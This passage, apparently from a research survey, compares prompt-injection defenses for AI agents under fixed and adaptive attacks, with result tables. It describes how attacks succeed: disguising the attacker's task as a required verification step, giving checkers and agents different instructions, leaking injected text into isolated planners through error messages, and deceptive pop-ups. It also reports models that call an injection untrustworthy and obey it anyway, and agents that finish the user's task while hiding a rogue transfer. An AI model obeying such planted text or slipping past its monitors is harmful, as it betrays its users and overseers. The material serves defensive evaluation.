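Li and colleagues also restricted where the attacker can write. In AgentDyn, an injection on a web page has to go in an advertisement, which an outsider could plausibly buy, whereas in AgentDojo it can appear in the main text of a harmless person's website.

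The main experiments used AgentDojo's standard injection. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, except in the last row, the results were:

| Defense | Family | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | In-band | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI detector | In-band | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard detector | In-band | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
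| PromptGuard 2 detector | In-band | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Progent | Out-of-band or hybrid | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Hybrid | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Out-of-band | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign (70B model) | In-band | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the twelve models. Its planner writes the program before the bank asks for a password, so the program has no step for providing one. An agent that completes no tasks also carries out no attacks, so CaMeL's perfect security score here does not measure how well it stops them.

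Progent can revise its rules during a task, but the agent still lost most of its utility. Li and colleagues found that the policy-writing model had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools. Mistakes built up over long tasks until Progent had blocked nearly every useful tool. Across the twelve models, the agent's utility with Progent and no attack ranged from 2% to 28%.

Over-blocking affected both families. The ProtectAI and PIGuard detectors treated ordinary guidance as an attack and stopped nearly all work. PromptGuard 2 reduced utility only when an attack was present, because it then discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed. Utility fell from 60% to 21%, and more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. AgentDyn shares some authors with DRIFT and PIGuard, so its results don't simply favor its authors' own defenses.

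Meta-SecAlign had the best balance of utility and security, but its result is hard to interpret. It completed 55% of the tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was fine-tuned from, completed only 10% without a defense. Training against injections is unlikely to explain that gap by itself, so the two models probably differ in something else, such as how reliably they format tool calls. Llama's attack success rate of 11.9% may also be low only because it was bad at using tools, which would hide part of the benefit of the training.

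Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. This put any system that relies on a person at a disadvantage. A real user of Progent could approve a new permission when the bank asked for a password. Such approvals might recover much of the lost utility, but they would add more prompts for people who already tend to click through them.

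CaMeL's zero also follows almost directly from the choice of tasks. Few of AgentDojo's tasks require the agent to change its plan, while all of AgentDyn's do. As a rough guide, if CaMeL completes 77% of predictable tasks and none of the others, and a share q of a user's work is unpredictable, its overall utility is

0.77 × (1 − q).

For an office that only pays routine invoices, q might be close to zero. If half the work involves surprises, utility drops to about 39%. Neither benchmark measures q for real users, so their results can't show how much utility a particular business would lose by using CaMeL.

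### Learning the rules from past runs

One response to rigid policies is to learn policies from what the agent normally does. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records where each argument of a tool call came from and compares the pattern with earlier runs. In the better of its two versions, a small classifier trained on those runs allows the call, blocks it or marks it as uncertain. An uncertain call is checked against a list of known values from harmless runs. If that check is inconclusive, an LLM compares the call with the user's request and with short excerpts of the untrusted text.

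On a dataset of 5,380 recorded runs, this version blocked 96.8% of successful attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. The LLM had to judge only 3.1% of actions. On runs from the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. These figures aren't directly comparable with Progent's or CaMeL's results on AgentDyn, which appear far worse, because they measure different things.

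Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry by replaying recorded runs instead of running the agent live. Their "utility" is the share of harmless, successful runs that Agent-Sentry would have let through, so tasks the agent would have failed anyway don't lower the score. In AgentDojo and AgentDyn, by contrast, the agent has to complete the task with the defense switched on.

The attack figures also leave out every injection that the model ignored. If 30% of injections work against an undefended agent, blocking 94.3% of those leaves 5.7% of 30%, or 1.7% of all attempts. This rate, which varies with the model, is the one to compare with Progent's 3.8% and SecureClaw's 0.6%.

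Agent-Sentry is a hybrid with weaknesses that a fixed attack wouldn't exploit. The agent's own model labels each argument with its source, although the classifier also checks whether the value appears in untrusted text. The final judge reads excerpts the attacker may have written. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks genuine except for the account number. Their alternative version replaces the classifier with rules and allows a call when no rule applies, which reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults.

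### Where the cost comes from

The check itself usually takes little time. SecureClaw took about 15 milliseconds to consult its policy, or 149 when it split the decision between two servers so that neither had the whole request. Ma and Schmid compare this with 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for a call to an LLM.

Extra model calls increase CaMeL's token use and ELBA's running time, but defended agents also complete fewer tasks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, Progent and SecureClaw each completed 9 fewer of the 97 tasks than the undefended agent, and CaMeL completed 39 fewer. Paying people to finish those tasks by hand would probably cost a business much more than the extra model calls.

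### What fixed attacks can still measure

Fixed attacks remain useful for checking coverage. If some tool can reach the outside world without passing through the monitor, a few hundred ordinary injections spread across all the tools have a fair chance of revealing it. This check covers only the tools a benchmark includes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn don't include a command shell, a single tool that can do almost anything. A developer can also rerun the same cases after changing a model or a policy to see whether anything has become worse. Utility without an attack doesn't depend on the injections, so those measurements stay useful even when the attacks are out of date.

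A low success rate on fixed attacks doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve. If each case had an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in n cases would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/n. For CaMeL's 629 cases, that is 0.5%. This bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same collection, and the 629 cases are far from independent because they come from 27 goals in one standard wording. More importantly, an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random, so CaMeL's theoretical guarantees are better evidence of its security than the lack of successful attacks in this test.

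For an in-band defense with no such guarantee, a near-zero score may mean only that the model has seen the attack before. Li and colleagues ran their main comparison on somewhat older models because they think developers have probably trained newer ones on the standard injection. Without any defense, that injection succeeded on AgentDyn 37.8% of the time with GPT-4o, 5.0% with GPT-5.1, 0.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% with GPT-5-mini.

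The last figure represents two successes in 560 cases, which leaves almost nothing for a defense to improve. Even if a defended run had no successes, there would be about a one in four chance of both falling in the undefended run if the defense had no effect. Six successes against none would be convincing, since a defense with no effect would produce that split with a probability of (1/2)⁶, or under 2%. At this success rate, a researcher would need about 1,700 cases to expect six successes, three times as many as AgentDyn has.

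ASB's direct injections still separate defended from undefended agents on recent models. Ma and Schmid measured success rates of 49.8% against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4, 64.6% against GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% against Qwen3.7-Plus. With SecureClaw, none of the 2,000 attacks succeeded on any of the three models. But newer models' resistance to planted text evidently doesn't extend to instructions in the request, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often indirect injections succeed.

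For indirect injection, benchmarks with fixed attacks now mostly measure how much utility a defense sacrifices. With GPT-5-mini on AgentDyn, Progent stopped the two attacks that would have succeeded but reduced utility without an attack from 65% to 23%. A developer looking only at those numbers would leave Progent out, which would be a sound decision if attackers kept using the standard injection. Li and colleagues also wrote injections by hand to suit AgentDyn's scenarios, and these succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. They describe the attacks in their benchmark as relatively weak and don't conclude that the newer models are secure.

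## Adaptive attacks on in-band defenses

An attacker whose injection fails can rewrite it and try again. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked twelve defenses this way. They got past all of them, and past most of them in more than 90% of cases. Most of the papers that proposed these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

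Others had found similar weaknesses earlier that year. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight indirect-injection defenses they tested. Attacks published in 2025, both by Jia and colleagues and by Pandya and colleagues, also showed that StruQ, SecAlign and several detectors were weaker than the original evaluations had suggested.

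### Four ways to find a working injection

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack that all follow the same repeated cycle. The attacker proposes an injection, runs it against the defended system, judges how close it came to succeeding, and uses the result to choose the next one.

- Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to work out which tokens to change. They are still unreliable on LLMs, so the team used them against only one defense.
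- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model. The model gets five tries at a case in each session and sees the target's reply and a score after each one.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of injections and has an LLM rewrite the promising ones, for up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

Two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. On a standard set of harmful requests, attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time, respectively. The user is the attacker in those tests, so the results are little evidence about planted text. The other ten defenses are more relevant to agents.

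The team tested two of those ten defenses on plain text tasks without tools. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case. Against DataSentinel, the attacker had to switch a model from one classification task to another while still passing the secret-word check. The attack passed the check every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

For the rest, the team used 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace environments, leaving out banking because they considered it less realistic for today's agents. The table gives results for two of the four models. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

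| Defense | Standard injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Utility without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| ProtectAI detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
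| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

The tenth defense, Meta-SecAlign, is itself a model. The standard injection succeeded against it 5% of the time, and the search succeeded 96% of the time.

The search also took few queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 queries, about the same as with no defense. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the effort an attack takes, especially against PIGuard. PIGuard resisted the attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of its ordinary tasks.

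Testing a model only with a fixed attack can be misleading. The standard injection never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, but the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. A developer relying on the standard injection would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defenses make a model no more robust than an undefended one. Most of their results support this, but spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That drop is too large to attribute to the choice of the 80 cases, though random variation in the search may explain part of it, because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. The team expects that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this.

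### Why the defenses gave way

Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as something the user's own task required. For example, the paragraph planted in the plumber's email presents a transfer as a required verification step. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against these injections, because the agent already treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

The attacks on StruQ mostly imitated instructions from a higher-ranking source. The attacks that got past the detectors often read like routine office notes, with no obvious attempt to override anything.

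The results for MELON separate the effect of searching for injections from the effect of knowing the defense. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the standard injection succeeded 23% of the time. Searching without any knowledge of MELON raised the success rate to 76%. Searching with knowledge of how it worked raised the rate to 95%, by finding injections that took effect in the real run but not in MELON's second run. Most of the gain came from searching, so keeping the defense secret would have given little protection.

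In the 29 scenarios that both the human contestants and the search software attempted, at least one contestant always succeeded, while the software succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the contestants, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the software had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software.

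The share of contest entries that succeeded is a poor measure of a defense. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in one Slack scenario, 28.8% of entries succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. The success rates also depend on who entered each challenge and how many entries they submitted, and participants varied widely in skill. In a later contest, participants found working injections against all 13 models tested (Dziemian et al., 2026).

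Nasr and colleagues let contestants watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and gave the search attack each detector's confidence score. Someone who emails a doctored invoice to a stranger's assistant sees neither. They would have to develop the attack on their own copy of the assistant, and it might not work on the stranger's.

The team also left out CaMeL and other systems that fix a plan before reading untrusted text, because injections in most of the test scenarios were bound to fail against such systems. The results are therefore strong evidence against in-band defenses, but they don't directly show how well out-of-band defenses resist a determined attacker.

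### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Developers often report how often a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63.0% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would be about 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, so the model resisted repeated attacks better than independence would predict, especially over 100 attempts.

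The likeliest reason is that some cases are much harder than others. An attacker soon succeeds in the easy cases, and further attempts go to the hard ones. Averaging over cases with unequal rates always gives a lower figure than the formula does with the average rate. Suppose, for example, that 63% of cases fall with probability 7.5% per attempt and the rest never fall:

| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Every case at 4.7% | 63% of cases at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
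|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

This simple model fits almost perfectly, but that doesn't prove that 37% of cases are safe. If an average of one in 10,000 attempts succeeded in each of those cases, the share of all cases with a successful attack within 100 attempts would rise only to 63.3%. An attacker who could make 10,000 attempts per case would still succeed in most of the 37%.

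Attempts may also depend on one another. Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the formula predicts if they are all variations on a bad idea, and more if the attacker learns from each failure.

### Learning from failed attempts

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attackers gain by learning from failed attempts. The researchers, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. For each of 1,024 tasks, they first tried one of these injections unchanged. If it failed, LLMs analyzed the agent's response and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. A separate check of the agent's answer, or of changes to the simulated accounts and files, determined whether the attack had worked.

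| Agent's model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Within 64, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

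The first column is almost useless for choosing a model. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 look safer than Claude Sonnet 5 on the original injections, but they were far easier to attack when attackers could change the injections.

The last column is closest to the invoice case because it covers attacks that have to change something, such as an account's state, rather than just distort the agent's answer. These attacks succeeded on 7.90% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 91.41% with Kimi K2, which shows that developers can make models considerably harder to hijack. Even with Sonnet 5, an attacker who stopped after 64 attempts still succeeded on about one task in thirteen.

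These results also suggest that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 314 of the 1,024 tasks, and in 284 of those they also succeeded against every other model, even though the search ran separately against each one.

### A detector that misses 5% of pages

Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on their collection and used it to screen pages before Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read them. If the detector flagged a page, the agent saw only a notice that the page had been blocked. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages carrying the original injections.

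| Attempts | No detector | With detector | Independent attempts at 4.00% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 27.9% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 92.7% |

The detector cut first-attempt successes by about two-thirds, but successes within 64 attempts by only a tenth. It raised the average number of attempts from 9.73 to 16.98, counting each failed search as 64. That would be little extra work for an attacker practicing on a private copy, who might send the victim's assistant only the version that succeeded.

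Without the detector, the attacker had succeeded in 78.91% of tasks by the eighth attempt. That is nearly three times the rate independent attempts would give, because each rewrite drew on earlier failures. Progress then slowed as only the hard tasks remained. These two effects happened to offset each other, so the success rate at 64 attempts closely matched the formula.

The detector also flagged 6.93% of harmless pages, and the agent completed 91.21% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.85%. Those drawbacks may be acceptable in a detector that stops casual attacks, the most common kind on websites.

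A user may not notice when an attack gets through. In 182 of the 194 attacks that succeeded despite the detector and changed something, the agent also finished the user's task. In the invoice case, the assistant would pay the plumber and report success, and the second transfer would be visible only on the bank statement.

### Pop-ups that look ordinary

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that don't look malicious on the screen. Agents that browse from screenshots see a pop-up asking them to sign in, prove they are human or allow notifications. Its button leads to the attacker's page or downloads the attacker's file, but the address appears only in the page's code. An attack succeeds if the agent types something into the attacker's sign-in form, allows notifications or requests the file before the defense stops it.

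Adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs against both kinds of agent tested. The averages cover ten defenses for agents that work from screenshots alone and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

Adaptation accounts for little of that average. With no defense, the original pop-ups already succeeded in 92.0% of runs against the screenshot agent and 89.3% against the other, and most defenses barely changed this. Adaptation mattered against the few defenses that had worked:

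| Defense | Agent | Original pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which checks screenshots for unusual visual patterns and suspicious phrases | With page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Worked examples of refusing an attack, added to the prompt | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, a model that checks each action against the user's task | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
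| DeAction | With page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

DeAction was the hardest defense to bypass when agents also saw the page elements. However, it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, so some of its resistance came from stopping legitimate work.

Some defenses failed as soon as the researchers switched to a different fixed attack. A detector called WARD stopped every attack on the agent given page elements when the attacks were pop-ups from an older benchmark, which state the malicious request openly. The same agent was compromised in at least 87% of runs with the new pop-ups, even before they were adapted.

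Zhang and colleagues then trained one version of WARD on their own pop-ups. It stopped all the original attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other agent. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. A network sandbox would have blocked the attacker's page, but it would also have blocked any site the user wanted to visit that wasn't on its allowlist.

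These rates probably don't apply to the strongest current agents. The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that may click on things a larger one would dismiss. The attacker was limited too, since the same small model wrote the pop-ups and had at most ten rounds to improve them.

The study also gives some evidence on whether practicing on a private copy works. The researchers took pop-ups that had succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B and showed them unchanged to agents running on two other models. With the same defenses in place, the attacks succeeded in more than 80% of runs in every combination tested. Both of the other models are also fairly small, so the result doesn't show that the pop-ups would work on a much larger one.

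### A defense that reports holding up

RETA, which trains a model to reason about whether each action follows from the user's task, has the best reported results of any in-band defense against adaptive attacks. He and colleagues ran six such attacks on AgentDojo, with these average success rates:

| Defense | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| PIGuard | 33.8% | 18.8% |
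| Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 3.75% |

The adaptive attacks were strong enough to expose a weak defense. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard held fixed attacks to a 3.33% success rate but did no better than an undefended model against adaptive ones. The strongest of the six adaptive attacks was an evolutionary search with settings taken from Nasr and colleagues. It succeeded in 57.5% of cases (23 of 40) against the undefended Qwen3-4B and in 7.5% (3 of 40) against RETA, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

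But an attacker who succeeds only 14.2% or 32.1% of the time against a model with no defense is not very strong. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case against two of their undefended models. The small models' limited ability to carry out any task can explain only part of the gap, because He and colleagues chose 40 cases in which the undefended model had already proved vulnerable. The results for Meta-SecAlign also suggest a weak attacker, since it let through 12.5% and 5.0% of attacks in this study, while a larger version let through 96% in the earlier study.

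The sample is also small, and with 3 successes in 40 cases, the true rate for similar cases could be as high as 20%. A real attacker could try all six methods on the same target. On Qwen3-4B, RETA let through 7 attacks in 240 runs, so such an attacker would have succeeded in 3 to 7 of the 40 cases (7.5% to 17.5%).

RETA's training is another reason for caution, because its attacker model trains only against a frozen, undefended copy of the agent's model and so can't find the weaknesses that remain after training. Nasr and colleagues argue from experience with image classifiers that training on attacks prepared in advance doesn't produce lasting robustness. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust only when new attacks were generated against them during training.

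Under adaptive attack, the RETA agent on Qwen3-4B also completed fewer of its users' tasks than Meta-SecAlign (55.8% compared with 69.2%). He et al. found that the agent sometimes refused to use information from a tool result even when the task depended on it.

In some of the attacks that succeeded, the model wrote that the injected instruction was untrustworthy and then made the tool call anyway. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in much larger models. They showed each model the same page twice, once asking whether it contained an injection and once as part of a task. Across fifteen models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it had flagged in the other test. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.83% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.59%. These figures count even partial compliance, so they overstate how often an attacker would fully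 succeed.

He and colleagues suggest fixing RETA by rewarding the model at each step for making tool calls that match its own reasoning. Their current training rewards only the quality of the reasoning and the final outcome, so a model can earn part of the reward for describing an attack correctly even while carrying it out.

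## Adaptive attacks on out-of-band defenses

Attacks broke in-band defenses by finding wording that a model would accept. No wording changes the result of a fixed check, so an attacker has to change something the check depends on or bypass it.

Researchers have tried adaptive attacks on out-of-band defenses much less often than on in-band defenses, and mostly on Progent. They report low success rates, but the attacks were fairly weak, and in some tests a language model's judgment rather than the defense's fixed check may have stopped them.

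### Ways around a fixed check

The most exposed part of Progent is the LLM that revises the rules after reading tool results. The planted paragraph could tell this model that the bank's verification procedure requires a second payee. Xiang and colleagues consider Progent vulnerable to adaptive attacks for this reason, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent's own, evaluate each revision. The new payee would count as an expansion, so someone would also have to approve it for the attack to succeed.

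The policy model can also fail without being attacked. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The policy model restricted which file the agent could read but not who could be paid, so an injection in the file could change the recipient. On fixed attacks, handwritten Progent policies let no attacks through on AgentDojo or ASB, while policies written by an LLM let through 2.7% and 6.3%, respectively.

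An attacker can target the labels in CaMeL, FIDES and FORGE by getting text into a place that the system treats as trusted. Under FORGE's finer policy, for example, an attacker who added an account to the bank customer's list of known payees could receive payments. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at this point, because someone has to decide which email header, passage or other agent to trust. They add that a monitor with access only to tool calls and results can't track how a model turned untrusted text into a tool-call argument.

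An attacker can also target the person who approves exceptions, by writing text that persuades a hurried reader as well as a model. Finally, the monitor and the software around it may have bugs that let untrusted text reach a model that should never see it.

Policy-compliant attacks need none of these targets and are a separate problem.

### Progent's test of its own weak point

Shi and colleagues attacked Progent's policy model themselves, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. They simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of permissions, so an attacker who fooled the policy model would get whatever permission it proposed.

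The evaluation used three attacks. The first was an injection addressed directly to the policy model, with an instruction to allow every tool. The second was an ordinary injection with an added reminder to update the policy to permit the attacker's tools. The third used AgentVigil, an automated method that searches for effective injections.

Shi and colleagues report that adaptive attacks increased the success rate only marginally. Narisetty and colleagues report success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for these attacks, compared with 1.0% for the standard injection.

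It is less clear what stopped the attacks. Automatic approval removed Progent's main protection against a manipulated policy model, but three obstacles remained: the rules already in force, GPT-4o's tendency not to add permissions the task didn't need, and the agent's resistance to the injection.

The existing rules are a strength of the design, since the first policy alone, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's request, cut the standard injection's success rate to 2.5%. But a policy model that reads planted instructions without following them is acting as an in-band defense. A longer search might well find wording that makes it follow them, as searches did against other models.

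Shi and colleagues also measured attack success with human review of the initial policy and every expansion, and the standard injection never succeeded. However, they assumed that the reviewer would never leave a payment's recipient unrestricted and would always reject a malicious address. The result therefore applies only to a perfect reviewer, because an attacker would try to cause the very mistakes this assumption rules out.

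### A repeat on a smaller model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They took the first eight user tasks from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace environments and paired each with every attacker goal. They left out the travel environment because the model kept getting stuck in long loops there. They ran the experiment three times.

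The adaptive attack was a single handwritten injection. It presented the attacker's action as harmless, already authorized and necessary, so that the policy model would add it to the list of allowed calls. Progent ran in its default configuration, which let the policy model widen the rules as well as narrow them.

| | No defense, standard injection | Progent, standard injection | Progent, adaptive injection |
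|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Attack success, mean** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| Utility under attack, banking | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Utility under attack, Slack | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Utility under attack, workspace | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| **Utility under attack, mean** | **45.2%** | **27.1%** | **25.8%** |

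Progent cut the standard injection's mean success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive injection did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues say this is consistent with the idea that out-of-band enforcement is harder to attack, but doesn't establish it.

The best evidence that Progent works comes from Banking, where attack success fell by nine-tenths with no loss of utility. In Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent was doing less. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

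The workspace results don't measure security, because the undefended model read the injections there and ignored them. In one run, it found an injected instruction in a calendar entry and went on to list the user's appointments. Progent had no successful attacks to prevent in that environment, yet it halved the agent's utility. The zeros from workspace also lower all three mean attack success rates. Without workspace, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%, in the same ratio as before.

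### Did the defense hold, or was the attack weak?

Oddly, an injection designed to defeat Progent succeeded less often than a generic one. Narisetty and colleagues think the disguise probably made the injection less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. They could have checked this by testing the disguised injection on the undefended agent, but they did not. If it succeeded only 5% of the time with no defense, a rate of 2.6% with Progent would be unimpressive.

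The adaptive injection did better only in the Banking environment, where its success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. Narisetty and colleagues describe this 1.8-point rise as within one standard deviation, but the standard deviations they report are 0.7 and 1.3 points.

The adaptive injection's higher success rate is still weak evidence of a bypass. AgentDojo has nine attacker goals in banking, so each run covers 72 cases, and the percentages amount to about 4 successes in 216 cases for the standard injection and 8 for the adaptive one. If the two injections were equally effective, chance alone would give the adaptive one at least 8 of the 12 successes about a fifth of the time. Even this calculation treats the three runs as independent, although they repeat the same cases.

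The small spread between runs can also be misleading. The mean of 2.6% has a reported standard deviation of just 0.04 points because the banking and Slack rates behind it, which each varied by more than a point, happened to offset each other. Repeating the same cases also doesn't measure how Progent would do on different tasks.

The larger problem is that, although the injection took account of how Progent works, Narisetty and colleagues didn't revise it after failures, a step included in the searches against in-band defenses. They ran the model on their own hardware, so they could have used its gradients to optimize the text, but they left that for future work. Their paper is not peer-reviewed, and their employer has a commercial interest in the result.

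Using Qwen2.5-7B to write the policies makes the result harder to interpret. A weak policy writer might be easier to mislead than GPT-4o, in which case the low attack success rate is encouraging. But it might also have written rules so strict that they blocked ordinary work as well as attacks, which would fit the loss of utility in Slack and workspace.

### How text gets past the isolation

Ji and colleagues looked for failures in a wider range of systems. They ran nine defenses against fixed attacks, mostly with GPT-4o, and studied the logs of attacks that got through. They identified six causes:

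- The defense lets the agent choose a tool that serves the attacker.
- It controls which tools the agent uses but not their arguments.
- Untrusted text reaches a planner that should be isolated from it.
- A model that checks text or actions makes a mistake.
- The policy doesn't cover the harmful call.
- A fine-tuned model doesn't apply its training to injections in tool results.

Mistaken judgments and poor generalization come from models, so they mainly affect in-band defenses. The other four can undermine even a defense that never relies on a model's judgment.

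One failure in CaMeL began with a programming error. The user had asked the agent to book a restaurant based on its rating. A review contained the rating, 4.6, followed by an instruction to reserve a hotel. CaMeL's planner had written code that tried to convert this text into a number. The conversion failed, and the error message quoted the review. CaMeL passed the message back to the planner so that it could fix its code, and the planner added the hotel reservation to the new version.

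Ji and colleagues point out that once the attacker's instruction is in the plan, the system treats it as its own. A developer could fix this particular leak by removing untrusted text from error messages. But the retry loop that Garby and colleagues criticized is also part of CaMeL's error handling, which suggests that the error-handling code deserves as much scrutiny as the policy check.

IsolateGPT, another system that separates planning from reading, also let untrusted text reach its planner. One model draws up a plan, separate models carry out its steps, and any call that isn't in the plan raises an alarm. Ji and colleagues defeated it with two emails. Text from the first reached the planner and caused it to include a tool for unlocking the user's front door in the plan. The second contained an instruction to unlock the door, and the call went through because it now matched the plan.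 They demonstrated this once and didn't measure a success rate.

### Adaptive attacks across several frameworks

Ji and colleagues then used AgentDojo to measure two other adaptive attacks. In the first, an LLM rewrote each of the attacker's goals to use tools that the user's request would probably need anyway. For example, if the user was working with files in cloud storage, the rewritten goal would have the agent copy private emails into a file and share it with the attacker, without sending any mail. The second attack gave different instructions to the agent and to the models checking it, so that the checkers would report nothing wrong.

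| Attack | Defense | Before adapting | After adapting | Family as tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals rewritten to use expected tools | CaMeL | 0.95% | 1.90% | Out-of-band, without its manually configured parts |
| | Tool filter | 1.05% | 3.06% | Out-of-band, but ignores arguments |
| | IsolateGPT | 0.48% | 1.91% | Hybrid |
| | LlamaFirewall | 0.84% | 3.37% | In-band |
| Separate instructions for agent and checkers | Task Shield | 2.07% | 5.37% | In-band |
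| | MELON | 0.95% | 4.53% | In-band |

The tool filter asks an LLM which tools the user's request needs and removes the others before the agent starts. LlamaFirewall and Task Shield use models to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's task. IsolateGPT counts as a hybrid because its planner can read text from an attacker.

Ji and colleagues emphasize that the first attack at least roughly doubled every success rate. The rates are still tiny in absolute terms. Successful attacks against CaMeL rose from 9 to 18 in 949 cases, and part of that increase may come from a change in scoring. AgentDojo's deterministic functions scored the original attacks, but an LLM scored the adapted ones because the functions couldn't recognize the rewritten goals.

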